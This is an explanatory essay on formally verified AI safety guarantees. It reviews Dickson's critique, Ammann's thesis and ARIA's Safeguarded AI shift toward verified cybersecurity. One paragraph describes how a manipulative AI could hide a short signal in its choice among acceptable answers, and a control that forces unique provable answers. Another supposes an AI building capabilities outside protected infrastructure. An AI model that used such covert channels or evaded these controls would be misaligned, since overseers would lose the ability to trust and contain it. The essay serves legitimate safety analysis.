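The argument works best for a plan that has to succeed the first time, with no chance to test or adjust it. Many dangerous plans allow testing, adjustment or repeated attempts. An attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts, even without being able to predict the result of any single attempt.

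Destruction can also require much less knowledge than protection. A saboteur who cuts a vehicle's brake line can predict that the vehicle won't stop without knowing anything about friction or ice. To guarantee that it will stop, an engineer has to account for friction, ice and sabotage. So even if there is a model good enough for the attack, there may not be one good enough for the defence.

Even when an AI has an excellent world model, defenders may not have one. A company that runs the AI can question it and inspect its workings. If criminals run a stolen copy, defenders may have to build their own world model. If the AI is openly available, both sides can use it, but attackers can start at once, while defenders still have to build, check and install a safeguard.

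People also need to be able to read the model to audit it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest getting readable code from a neural network either by having the network write down what it has learned or by having a second AI extract it from the network's internal activity. Neither method is dependable yet. The language models in the game experiments left out rules even when they were given examples of them, and Balogh and Jelasity found chess networks whose readable picture of the board had little influence on their moves. The model a defender extracts from an AI could therefore be clear and accurate but different from the one the AI uses to plan.

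### From software to conversation

The evidence suggests a rough order, from the domains where an adequate model is most likely to those where it is least likely.

| Domain | Main reason for confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Designers wrote down how processors and networks should behave, and tests are cheap to repeat | Hardware faults, timing, and other people's programs |
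| Engineered control systems | The physics is well understood, and owners can often close off the area | Wear, weather, and people who enter the area |
| Power grids | The physics is well understood, and operators measure the grid all the time | Customers who all act at once, storms, and deliberate attacks |
| Biology | Some narrow questions, such as whether a virus can enter a cell, may have cautious answers | Routes to harm that nobody has thought of, and evolution |
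| Human behaviour and language | Large groups are sometimes predictable on average | Individuals, and the effects of what an AI tells them |

The order also depends on what the proof has to establish. In the debate over Dickson's essay, a programmer who favours software with built-in proofs argued that it is feasible to prove that a program resists attack, but much harder to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The second proof would require a model of every system the program might contact.

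This is a good reason to limit the proof to the system that needs protection. A power company can describe its own control software, but nobody can describe everything a powerful AI might affect. Omohundro took this view in the same debate, saying the aim was to secure infrastructure against AI attacks. Another participant objected that an AI could build what it needed outside the protected infrastructure, a problem Omohundro called potentially huge.

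Power grids are in the middle of the table partly because they depend on people. Ammann thinks the approach is less suitable when safety depends on individual choices that don't average out. Suppose each of a million households has an independent 5% chance of running a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. The expected demand is 100 megawatts, and it typically varies by less than half a megawatt, so the grid's operator doesn't need to predict what each household will do. But if every household switches on a kettle when a football match ends, the demand is 2,000 megawatts. An AI that gave the same advice to a million households could have a similar effect, and a model that treated their choices as independent would fail to predict it.

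Language is the hardest case. Dickson asks how anyone could model whether a chatbot's reply will spread misinformation. The reader might post the reply online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know whose minds to include. It is also unclear what the specification should forbid, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit.

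Ammann suggests a way to use a potentially manipulative AI without modeling human psychology. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could carry about ten bits, which might be enough for a short hidden signal. The method could work for a scheduling problem with exactly one best solution, but not for ordinary conversation, where many replies are acceptable. It also wouldn't stop somebody from using a correct answer to do damage.

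### How ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has had to make these choices in spending its £59 million budget. It originally aimed to show that AI could run physical systems under quantitative safety guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine British research teams that would develop such guarantees for safety-critical uses. One of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

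In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple had found every leading model of the previous year more capable than expected, and now thought that AI would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's help.

ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects would continue. It explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems connected to it, so protecting likely targets becomes more urgent if anyone can run a dangerous system without one.

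Cybersecurity became the first focus. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple proposed starting with a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. He also noted that researchers learn from their results much faster in information technology. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20 million for projects that would run in eight-week sprints, and asked for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". ARIA now funds eight projects with £22 million, for targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

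ARIA still hopes to reach physical systems, including energy, transport and medical devices, as the tools improve, according to Ammann's thesis, which leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. The thesis sets more modest aims for scientific models of subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, where researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness.

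A consistency check could still catch a hospital model that predicts more patients than the epidemic model predicts will fall ill. But if both models used the same wrong infection rate, they would pass the check. For these subjects, the programme may therefore end up using a proof checker to establish that the models are consistent, and relying on other evidence to judge whether they match the world.

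The change of course is only weak evidence for Dickson's view. ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason, and didn't report that its teams had failed to build adequate models of supply chains or other physical systems. The teams' results will be better evidence. Still, when time became short, ARIA chose the domain where models are easiest to write and test.

### Dickson's forecasts two years later

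Dickson's main forecast was that strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world would not arrive in the near term. This has held so far, and no one has publicly demonstrated a drone that provably can't hurt anyone or a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make anything harmful. Dickson also expected automated cars to become safer without any guarantee that they wouldn't crash. Waymo's record fits this, since its cars crash less often than human drivers but still drove into a freeway closure.

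The forecast about AI assistance has been less accurate. Dickson wrote that major AI support for verification against significant AI threats would come with superintelligence, if it came at all. But cyberattacks are a significant AI threat, and in 2026 Claude proved that hundreds of test programs built from widely used software libraries can't crash on inputs below a set size. Omohundro had cited experts who correctly predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026.

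Dickson's narrower claim, that AI would help much less with models than with proofs, has held up better. Language models can now write a world model in minutes, an advance on what was possible in 2024. But in the tests by Djaffal and colleagues, nearly all the game models ran and most didn't match their references, even though the games were small and had written rules.

Dickson's forecast about data is harder to judge. As Dickson predicted, nobody has the measurements for a complete simulation of a human body. But if Ammann is right about viruses, a useful guarantee would need a reliable list of the ways a virus can enter a human cell rather than those measurements. Researchers could test that list in the laboratory long before anyone could simulate a whole person, by checking whether viruses that the method had cleared as harmless could infect human cells in a dish.
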